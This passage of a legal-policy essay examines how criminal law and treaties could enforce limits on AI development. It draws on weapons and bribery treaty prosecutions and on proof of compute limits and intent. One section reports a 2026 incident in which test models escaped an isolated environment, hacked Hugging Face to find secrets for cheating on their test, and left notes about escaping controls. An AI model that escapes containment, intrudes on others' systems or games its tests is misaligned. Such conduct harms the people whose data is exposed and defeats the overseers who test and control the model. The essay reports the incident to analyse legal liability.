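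Foreign governments look like better substitutes. They have intelligence agencies, and under the Habré judgment a treaty partner can enforce a duty to prosecute without showing that it was injured. But Belgium could sue Senegal only because Senegal had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention against Torture. The United States and China both ratified the convention with reservations rejecting that jurisdiction, so Belgium could not have brought the same case against either. To allow such cases against them, an AI treaty would have to forbid these reservations, and both countries would still have to sign it.

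Governments also have other interests to bargain for, so a foreign ministry might well drop its complaint about an AI company in exchange for a tariff cut, which would be of little use to a murdered man's relatives. Belgium acted only after victims living there had persuaded a Belgian judge to take their complaint. None of these histories includes a case that a foreign government began without victims pressing for it and that ended with a powerful person in prison.

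Human rights cases may overstate how hard it would be to prosecute AI developers, since the state is usually implicated in the crime. Prosecutors routinely charge people over breaches that have not yet hurt anyone, such as exporting controlled equipment without a licence, when a specialist agency has found the breach and referred it to them. Prosecutions under an AI treaty would depend on such an agency, and on whether its own government let it do the job.

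## Evidence from weapons and bribery treaties

Most defendants in the human rights cases were soldiers, police officers or politicians. Weapons and bribery treaties also affect scientists, suppliers and company managers, whose work is closer to an AI developer's. Several draft AI treaties already borrow from arms control.

### Which weapons treaties require a criminal law

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban similar activities but treat individuals differently. Article IV of the biological convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory, so a government could argue that a licensing system is enough. Article VII of the chemical convention expressly requires states to criminalise. Each state must prohibit people and companies from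 doing anything the convention forbids states to do, enact "penal legislation" to that effect, and extend that legislation to its nationals abroad.

The biological and chemical weapons conventions do not go as far as the torture convention. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) points out that they do not require a state to claim jurisdiction over a foreigner who worked on such weapons elsewhere and is now on its territory. They also have no provisions on extradition. A chemist who breaks the law in one country and moves to another may therefore be safe there, unless the two countries have an ordinary extradition treaty that covers the offence.

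The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical convention, tracks which members have passed the necessary laws. The table uses figures from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). "Minimum measures" are those every member needs, including prohibitions, penalties and controls on dangerous chemicals.

| Members that reported | 2013 | July 2025 |
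|---|---|---|
| Some implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| Legislation covering all the minimum measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law that fully covers nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| No legislation, or no information | 47 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the convention took effect, a third of its 193 members still lack some or all of the minimum measures. The number with all of them has risen by about two a year since 2013. Of the 27 members in the last row, 25 have told the OPCW they are working on a draft law. These figures are self-reported, and some governments have reported less complete laws than they had claimed in earlier years.

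The other two are Eritrea and Papua New Guinea. Gaps like these would matter little to an AI treaty at first, because few countries have the chips for a banned training run. They would matter more if a developer looked for a country without such a law.

Keeping the laws up to date is harder. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its list of most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 members that the change applied in national law. An AI treaty would probably have to change its compute limits more often than the convention changes its list. A national statute could refer to whatever limit the treaty currently sets, so that parliament would not have to vote on each change.

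The biological convention has no equivalent of the OPCW to check members' laws. Pearson and Sims's *National Implementation Measures* reports that only some states had passed laws under article IV. It cites the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway as a reason to have such laws. Japan tried the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect responsible, mainly for murder. The country had no law specifically against making sarin until a month after the attack.

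In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to fill some of these gaps with Resolution 1540. Every UN member must adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council used its power to bind all members, so no government had to ratify the resolution. But each state sets its own penalties, and the committee that collects reports on national laws cannot make any state prosecute. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority, which excludes scientists in official weapons programmes.

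If the United States and China agreed, a similar resolution could almost immediately require every country to criminalise banned training. But if it used the same definition, it would not apply to a company whose government had approved the training.

### How many people have been prosecuted

The OPCW's annual overview covers laws but not trials, and there seems to be no official count of prosecutions. Few cases are publicly known. Many of the American ones involve would-be poisoners, such as Jason Siesser of Missouri, who received 12 years in 2021 for trying to buy a lethal chemical online. Cases against suppliers and engineers are rarer, and most did not depend on a treaty's penal clause.

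Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, during the 1980s. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was soon free and moved to Baghdad, where he lived until the 2003 invasion. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004.

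Prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. In 2005 a court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge because it could not establish that he knew of the Iraqi government's genocidal intent. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Supreme Court reduced the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

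The Chemical Weapons Convention played no part in the charges because van Anraat's sales ended nine years before it took effect. Prosecutors relied on the law of war crimes and had to connect his chemicals to actual attacks. They could not use this approach against an AI developer whose banned model had not yet harmed anyone.

A Belgian case required much less proof. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three companies and two managers for shipping isopropanol to Syria without the licences that European Union rules required. Isopropanol is an ingredient of sarin but also a common solvent, and prosecutors did not need to show that Syria had turned these shipments into weapons. The managers received suspended sentences. Breaking a compute limit would be a similar offence, fairly easy to prove but hard to punish severely if nobody has been hurt.

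### Bond v. United States

The best-known prosecution under a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention arose from a personal dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. In revenge, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

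Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon and with stealing mail. Like the convention, the American statute treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. In 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices ruled in her favour on the weapons charges. The majority held that the statute did not cover local assaults because Congress had not clearly said that it did. Three justices would have held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to use a treaty to punish such conduct.

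The constitutional objection would be much weaker for AI, because Congress can already regulate interstate commerce and a large training run clearly affects it. The problem with definitions could easily recur, since a statute against "developing superintelligence" would invite the same narrow reading as the word "weapon" did. An exact compute limit would avoid the narrow reading, but developers might get around it with a new method. The convention's drafters used a broad definition to prevent this kind of evasion, so that nobody could avoid the ban by inventing a new poison.

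### The engineers of the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who helped build his country's nuclear bomb, sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He relied on a network of European engineers and workshops in several countries. The network began to collapse in October 2003, when American, British, German and Italian officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

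The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, does not require states to prosecute individuals. Several countries nevertheless convicted members of the network under their own laws on nuclear material, weapons and exports.

| Defendant | Convicted in | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa, 2007 | 18 years, suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa, 2008 | 13 years, suspended |
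| Gotthard Lerch | Germany, 2008 | 5½ years |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | 50 months |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | 41 months |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | 24 months, suspended |

Wisser and Geiges had worked on a system to feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges. Johan Meyer, whose South African factory built it, avoided prosecution by agreeing to testify against them. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence. A second court convicted him after he reached a deal with prosecutors.

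The Swiss case shows how a friendly government can obstruct a prosecution even after the police have made arrests. The Tinners, a father and two sons, had secretly helped the US Central Intelligence Agency. In 2007 the Swiss government had many of the case files shredded, saying they contained nuclear weapon designs. The Tinners eventually pleaded guilty under a shortened procedure, and the sons had already served their sentences while awaiting trial.

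Khan never stood trial in Pakistan. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He spent five years under house arrest, while Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him. Many Pakistanis regarded him as a national hero until his death in 2021. Pakistan, which built its bomb partly with Khan's help, protected him even though countries that had gained nothing from the network were willing to convict its engineers. Under an AI treaty, a country could easily protect the head of its national laboratory in the same way while other countries prosecute the laboratory's foreign contractors.

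### The Harvard Sussex draft

In 1996 the Harvard Sussex Program, a joint university project on chemical and biological weapons, began to draft a treaty that would have filled many of these gaps. Its directors, Meselson and Robinson, describe a treaty that would make it an international crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use either kind of weapon. It would also be a crime to order these acts, help with them, or build a factory for them. A state would have to extradite or prosecute any suspect on its territory, whatever their nationality.

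The draft has a defence for people who "reasonably believed" their work was lawful, but none for officials or people following orders. It does not allow states to attach reservations. An AI treaty could copy most of this structure, replacing the definition of a weapon with a compute limit.

Governments were initially receptive to the idea. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002. Britain listed it that April among its options for strengthening the ban on biological weapons, and said in November that it was ready to see the measure taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought negotiators could agree on a text within a year. But states never adopted the draft, and the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* still describes it as a possible future addition to the two conventions.

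Governments do not seem to have explained publicly why they let the draft drop, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. The timing was poor, because members of the biological convention had spent years negotiating an inspection system that collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected it. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) describes the two decades since as wasted. The draft also competed with a narrower idea. The OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) warned of efforts to punish only the use of biological weapons, and only with "lethal intent", which would have left out the scientists who develop them.

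Resolution 1540 probably removed any remaining urgency behind the Harvard Sussex draft. After the attacks of September 2001, governments were most worried about terrorists, and the resolution dealt with terrorists without exposing any government's own scientists to arrest abroad. I suspect the draft's main political weakness was that it would have exposed those scientists to arrest.

At the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons*, held in Cambridge in 1998, officials and advisers who discussed the text foresaw other difficulties. States without nuclear weapons might ask why only the weapons of poorer countries should become international crimes. The offences might also cover too many people, including someone who built a factory with both civilian and military uses and could not have known which its owners would choose.

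One participant also suggested an amnesty for technical staff who testify, because people have little reason to leave a weapons programme if they expect to go to prison anyway.

### The bribery convention

Until the late 1990s, most governments did not punish their companies for bribing foreign officials, and in some countries the bribes were tax-deductible. The United States had banned such bribes in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and American companies complained that their competitors could still pay them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, responded with its Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999.

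The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to make it a crime for anyone to bribe a foreign official to win business. The penalties must be comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials, and for individuals they must include prison terms long enough to allow extradition. Parties must also hold companies liable, with fines where their law does not recognise corporate crime. Under article 5, "considerations of national economic interest" and the identity of the suspect must not influence prosecutors. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to stop governments from protecting their leading companies.

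The OECD has no court, so it relies on peer review. Officials from other parties examine each country in successive rounds, looking first at the wording of its law and later at its record of enforcement. They visit the country and hear from businesses and campaigners as well as the government, and the country cannot veto their report. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* notes that Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has called this the "gold standard" of monitoring. If a country ignores the report's recommendations, the other parties can send a senior delegation or publicly criticise it.

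The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026) reports that, by the end of 2024, the convention's 46 parties had together convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings. That is about 29 individuals a year. But sixteen parties, or 35 per cent, had reported no sanctions of any kind. Some of them may have few companies that do business abroad, so a lack of sanctions does not always indicate neglect.

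Enforcement has also shifted towards companies. *OECD Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report*, a summary of the 2020 figures on the Dutch legal site BijzonderStrafrecht.nl, gives totals of 684 individuals and 245 companies. Over the next four years, the number of companies rose by 29 per cent and the number of individuals by 10 per cent. The OECD links the rise to settlements without a trial, which prosecutors find easier to obtain. If prosecutions of AI developers followed the same path, companies would pay settlements and their executives would rarely face the prison sentences that are supposed to make individual liability worthwhile.

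The review is better at changing laws than at producing trials. Belgium extended its time limits for prosecution and strengthened its rules on companies after its 2013 review. But the Belga News Agency's *OECD* reports that Belgium had since convicted only five individuals and sanctioned no companies. South Africa opened 18 new investigations after its 2014 review but did not start its first court case until 2019, according to Creamer Media's *OECD outlines progress made by South Africa on anti-bribery measures* (2025).

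Article 5 has not stopped governments from protecting important companies either. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating payments by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, connected to sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and the office dropped the case. The House of Lords ruled in 2008 that dropping it was lawful.

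The OECD's examiners criticised Britain severely in peer review, which probably helped bring about the much stricter Bribery Act that Parliament passed in 2010. BAE's large penalty, however, came from a prosecution in the United States, where the company pleaded guilty the same year to making false statements about its compliance programme and paid a $400 million fine.

### When the United States prosecutes first

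American prosecutors can charge many foreign companies under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, such as those whose shares trade in New York. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) found that a country was about twenty times as likely to enforce its own foreign bribery law after the United States had taken action against one of that country's companies or citizens.

A multiple this large is possible only where enforcement was rare, since a 10 per cent chance of acting cannot rise twentyfold. It is far larger than the odds ratio of about 2.3 that Dancy and Sikkink found for joining every individual-liability treaty, although the two studies measure different things. A strong effect is plausible because American investigators can pass on evidence, and a government that sees its companies pay fines to the US Treasury may prefer to handle the next case itself.

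The figure may exaggerate the effect, because a large scandal can attract prosecutors in several countries at once. Munich prosecutors raided the offices of Siemens, the German engineering group, in November 2006, two years before the company agreed to pay $800 million to the American authorities. In such a case, enforcement at home is not a response to an American penalty. Countries with many large exporters also tend to produce more bribery cases for both domestic and foreign prosecutors to pursue.

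Another disadvantage of relying on one powerful state is that its policy can change. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the act, and new guidelines followed in June. According to Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*, prosecutors now give priority to cases that involve drug cartels, national security or harm to American competitors, and leave other countries to handle more of the cases with weak American connections. Prosecutions have continued, however. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for December 2025* describes the conviction that month of Ramon Rovirosa for his part in bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company.

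### Whether companies pay fewer bribes

Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied whether the convention changes what companies do, using surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam, where officials often expected bribes. Because managers would not readily admit to a crime, the surveys showed each manager a list of activities and asked only how many of them the company had done. Some lists included paying a bribe, and the others were the same except for that item.

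Suppose managers with the shorter list report an average of 1.8 activities and those with the longer list report 2.0. The difference implies that about 20 per cent of the companies paid bribes, although nobody can tell which ones.

Jensen and Malesky compared companies from the convention's member countries with companies from other countries, before and after the OECD began a tougher round of peer review in 2010. Bribery by companies from member countries fell relative to the rest. This finding is some of the best evidence that an international agreement can change the behaviour of private companies, because the study measured conduct and not just laws or trials. The finding also suggests that the review mattered, since members had already been required to criminalise bribery for a decade.

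However, Britain passed its Bribery Act in the same year, and other countries may also have been tightening their laws for their own reasons. The comparison is also weakened by a possibility that Jensen and Malesky themselves raised in a 2021 article with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford. They argued that the convention may have increased bribery by companies from countries outside it, as these companies took advantage of their competitors' restraint.

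In that case, comparing the two groups overstates the benefit. If bribery fell from 20 to 15 per cent among members' companies and rose from 20 to 25 per cent among the others, the relative improvement would be 10 percentage points, but total bribery would be unchanged if each group had the same number of companies.

The same thing could happen with AI. Some countries might not join a treaty, just as China has not joined the OECD's bribery convention. If developers in member countries stopped large training runs, a developer elsewhere would have more to gain from continuing and could hire their staff. Punishing individuals in member countries would not solve this problem.

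### He Jiankui

China imprisoned a well-known scientist, He Jiankui, though no treaty required it to. In November 2018, the Shenzhen biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment as reckless.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. According to the court, the three had forged ethical review documents and knowingly broken national rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

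No treaty bound China to punish him. A 1997 European convention on biomedicine forbids heritable changes to the human genome, but China has not joined it. Chinese law also had no specific crime of editing embryos for pregnancy, so prosecutors used an existing offence. The legislature added a specific one in 2021. The court sentenced him 13 months after his announcement, far less time than any of the human rights cases took.

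He Jiankui had announced the experiment himself, though, and it had embarrassed the government, so Chinese officials had little reason to protect him. They might behave very differently towards engineers whose secret training run had put China ahead of the United States. His case is better evidence that professional outrage can lead to a prosecution, but AI researchers are much more divided about large training runs than biologists were about his experiment.

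### Which features go with enforcement

The table compares the treaties on the three features most likely to explain enforcement.

| Treaty | Duty to criminalise | Peer review of enforcement | Powerful state that prosecutes foreigners | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Not explicit | No | No | Patchy laws |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No; the OPCW tracks laws | Rarely | Laws in 166 of 193 members; few known trials |
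| Nuclear non-proliferation | No | No | Mostly through diplomatic and intelligence pressure | Several convictions in the Khan network, with light sentences |
| Bribery | Yes | Yes | Yes, the United States | At least 752 individuals sanctioned; none in 16 of 46 parties |

A comparison of only four treaties cannot reliably separate the effects of their different features. Bribery is also much more common than work on chemical weapons, so it would lead to more trials under any treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention may have led to few prosecutions partly because few people break it.

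A penal clause appears to help mainly by getting countries to pass statutes. Even that takes decades in some countries, and the Khan cases show that prosecutors can bring charges without such a clause if national law already covers the conduct. Most countries have no such law for AI, so the clause would matter more than it did for nuclear exports. Peer review adds pressure to enforce the statute, and Jensen and Malesky's results suggest that companies notice. The evidence is strongest for the effect of a powerful foreign prosecutor, though the size of that effect is in doubt.

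This feature would also be the hardest to reproduce. The United States enforces bribery law against companies from allied countries, which need access to its markets and seldom retaliate. It would have much more trouble with China. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Within days China detained two Canadians. All three went home in September 2021, after she reached an agreement with American prosecutors that spared her a trial.

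American developers would be even safer from foreign prosecution, because no other country has prosecuted American executives nearly as often as the United States prosecutes foreigners. American pressure would therefore probably help enforce an AI treaty against a laboratory in Europe or South Korea. In the two countries with the most advanced laboratories, enforcement would have to rely on peer review and on each government's fear that the other would stop complying.

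## What a prosecutor would have to prove against an AI developer

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's drafts do, and a member state has made it a crime to exceed the limit. A company there trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its chief executive approves the budget, its research head orders the run, a team lead supervises it, an engineer keeps it going, and a cloud provider rents out the chips. The research head then moves to a state that has not joined the treaty.

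To convict someone over a training run, a prosecutor would have to prove that the run exceeded the legal limit, that the accused had the mental state the statute requires, and that the accused contributed to the run in a way the law punishes. The court would also need jurisdiction and, in many countries, the accused would have to be present at trial.

### Proving that the run was too large

The prosecutor could calculate the compute in two ways and compare the results. Invoices show that the company used 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 29 days. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft rates each chip at 990 trillion operations a second, but real training runs achieve only part of that. At 40 per cent of the rated speed, the chips together perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations a day, or 5 × 10²⁴ over the whole run.

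A prosecutor could also estimate the number of operations used in training from the company's files. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. With 100 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens, the result is again about 5 × 10²⁴.

Defence experts might dispute the 40 per cent figure, but at 30 per cent the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴, still over the legal limit. The argument would help a company whose run was estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁴, because an error of 10 per cent could put that run within the limit.

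The company might also claim that it did five lawful runs of 10²⁴ each. If all five trained the same model, this defense fails under the MIRI draft, because the limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower. If the company trained five separate models and then merged them, a court would have to decide whether merging counts as training, because the draft defines training broadly but does not mention merging.

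The draft could be unfair to a company that is partway through training a model when the treaty takes effect. It treats any training of an AI "created before this Treaty entered into force" as further training. If a half-trained model counts as "created", the company would have about 14 hours of training left at this rate.

The agency's executive council can also exempt activities such as medical technology from the limit by a two-thirds vote. A company with an exemption would presumably present it as evidence, so exemptions should rarely cause difficulty for a prosecutor.

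### Proving that research was restricted

The prosecutor might instead charge the research head with inventing the training method behind the model. The MIRI draft's restrictions cover improvements to methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development". Researchers usually find out whether an idea does this by testing it. If he tested 20 ideas and only the last one worked, it is unclear whether he committed 20 offences, one, or none until the last test succeeded.

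American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they prohibit, and the European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires criminal law to be clear. The draft makes vagueness a bigger problem by letting the agency's research division change what is restricted. However, the division must also answer researchers' questions about what is restricted. A national law could give researchers fair warning by making it an offence to continue a project after the division has told them in writing that it is banned.

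Free speech is a harder problem, because the draft also forbids teaching and publishing banned research. In 1979 the US government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could treat such ideas as secret from the moment someone thinks of them.

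A ban on helping a particular illegal project would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even on peaceful activities. By analogy, a state might be able to punish the research head for advising a banned training run, but perhaps not for explaining the same method at a conference.

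The state could not fairly punish the research head for a paper he published before the ban, when the work was still lawful. But the draft also prohibits "hosting" banned research, so a university that left the paper on its website might commit a new offence every day. The compute limit raises far fewer of these difficulties, so a government that wanted convictions would do better to start with that limit.

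### What the accused knew or intended

Criminal law distinguishes several mental elements, and whether "I thought it was safe" is a defence depends on which one the offence requires. The table applies them to an offence of endangering humanity, similar to McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide.

| Mental element | What the prosecution must show | Effect of a sincere belief that the model was safe |
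|---|---|---|
| Intention | The accused wanted to endanger humanity | Defeats the charge |
| Knowledge | The accused was practically certain that the model would endanger humanity | Defeats the charge |
| Recklessness | The accused saw a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead | Defeats the charge only if the accused saw no such risk |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the same job would have seen the risk | No defence if the belief was unreasonable |

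The main dispute in most trials would be whether the defendant was reckless. A research head who thought the model was probably safe, but had told colleagues there was a 5 per cent chance of disaster, has admitted seeing a risk. His lawyers would argue that the risk was justified because the model might cure diseases or because a rival would have built it anyway. A jury would then have the difficult task of weighing the value of the technology against the chance of extinction.

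For the compute offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the research head knew the run would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. His opinion of the model's safety would be irrelevant, except perhaps at sentencing. An honest mistake about the size of the run would be a defence to a charge of knowingly exceeding the limit. Not knowing about the limit usually would not be a defence, unless the statute required a "wilful" breach.

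The chief executive might try to avoid knowing whether the run was illegal by telling her staff never to put the compute total in writing. American prosecutors could still prove knowledge by showing that she believed the run was very probably illegal and deliberately avoided confirming it, but not by showing merely that she failed to ask.

An international court would probably set a higher standard. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless a particular crime provides otherwise (Coco 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). The International Criminal Court has interpreted knowledge to mean a high degree of certainty about the result. Someone who thinks a training run has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is far from certain that it will. If states ever made dangerous AI development a crime under the statute, they would have to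 specify that recklessness is enough, or the court could hardly convict anyone.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for the war crime of attacking civilians. Negligence is generally insufficient, and Coco points out that people who fail to test an AI system properly may therefore escape prosecution for an international crime. He suggests that states could lower the standard for AI. He also discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, for "ultrahazardous" attacks that use AI. Strict liability may be reasonable for fining a company, but it would be much harder to justify for imprisoning an engineer who took every precaution.

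### When an AI agent does the damage

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to prove intent if the offence depended on what a model did. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to test their hacking abilities in what should have been an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (WTOP News, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

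California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges in the complaint that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

The American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, so to charge one of them with hacking, a prosecutor would have to show that this person intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Nothing OpenAI or California has said publicly suggests anyone did. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers about whether to use this act, consumer regulation or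 new laws against AI companies in such cases.

Coco explains why other legal doctrines would not help a prosecutor much. A person can be guilty of aiding a crime, or of failing to stop a subordinate's crime, only if somebody has committed one. An AI agent cannot form criminal intent in law, so an attack that agents carried out by themselves may not be a crime. Coco also does not think a machine can be a "subordinate". Some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act.

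Whether the Hugging Face attack belongs in that category is debatable. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by WTOP News, objects to blaming the technology because switching off safeguards is "a human decision". Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI had written in August that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can foresee a risk without directing the result, which is roughly the difference between recklessness and intention.

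If the law had an offence of reckless testing, a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular employee knew before the test began. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these cases are self-reported and are not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. Even if the number is right, an incident in September could not prove what anyone knew in July. An earlier incident would matter only if the person who approved the test had heard about it.

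The evidence a prosecutor would need may well exist. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Those notes would help reconstruct the Hugging Face hack, but emails and risk assessments would be better evidence of what the staff knew.

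According to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told. This delay could help the defense, because people who don't know about an attack cannot be directing it. But a prosecutor could also use it to argue that the monitoring was negligent.

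### Whether anyone opened a criminal inquiry

The official action reported so far is civil or political. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws in August. The US Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). That was a political criticism, not a legal finding. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders supervise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

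None of these reports mentions a criminal charge against OpenAI or its staff, or a criminal investigation of them. Investigators often keep such inquiries secret, so an investigation could still exist.

California's civil case is easier to bring because it doesn't depend on proving that an employee intended the attack. Bonta claims that OpenAI used unlawful or deceptive business practices and created a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint names the company and its parent foundation as defendants, and lists 100 unnamed defendants so that the state can add others later.

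The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, which is one way of counting, each defendant would owe $1.75 million. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and these could cost the company far more.

A separate private lawsuit alleges that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, but OpenAI says the claim has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that companies should face legal action for such intrusions (Boursorama, *Incident OpenAI*, 2026). Hugging Face chose not to sue, however (ABC Color, *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos*, 2026).

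A prosecutor in the invented case would avoid most of these difficulties. People chose to start the run and not to stop it, and the offence is complete when the run passes 10²⁴ FLOP, late on the sixth day, even if the model never does anything unexpected.

### Executives, engineers and cloud providers

The research head is the easiest person to convict. He ordered the run, and his instruction to use 5,000 chips for a month is good evidence that he knew its size. He would also count as a joint perpetrator under the ICC's case law, which requires an "essential" contribution to a common plan, meaning the plan would have failed without it. The team lead committed the offence herself, because she watched the total pass the limit and kept the chips running.

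The chief executive approved a budget and may say that the number of chips meant nothing to her, but she could still be liable under the doctrine of superior responsibility. Coco lists three elements: the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The Rome Statute requires that a civilian superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A memo on the sixth day that read "we are over the treaty limit" would probably meet this requirement, but a vague remark about a big run would not.

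The duties to prevent and to punish are separate, and an AI statute could apply both to executives. A chief executive who learned about the run only after it had finished would then still have to discipline those responsible or report them, which would give her a reason to report a breach she had no part in.

Some national laws require prosecutors to prove less. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food contaminated by rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended or even knew about each violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250. Courts have been more willing to accept this kind of liability because the penalties are usually light, so it would be a weak basis for a long prison sentence.

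The engineer replaced faulty chips and restarted the software when it crashed. Whether that makes him guilty of aiding the crime depends on which law applies. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, he is guilty if his help had a substantial effect on the crime and he knew he was assisting it. The Rome Statute requires that he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. He could argue that his purpose was to do his job, and a court might believe him.

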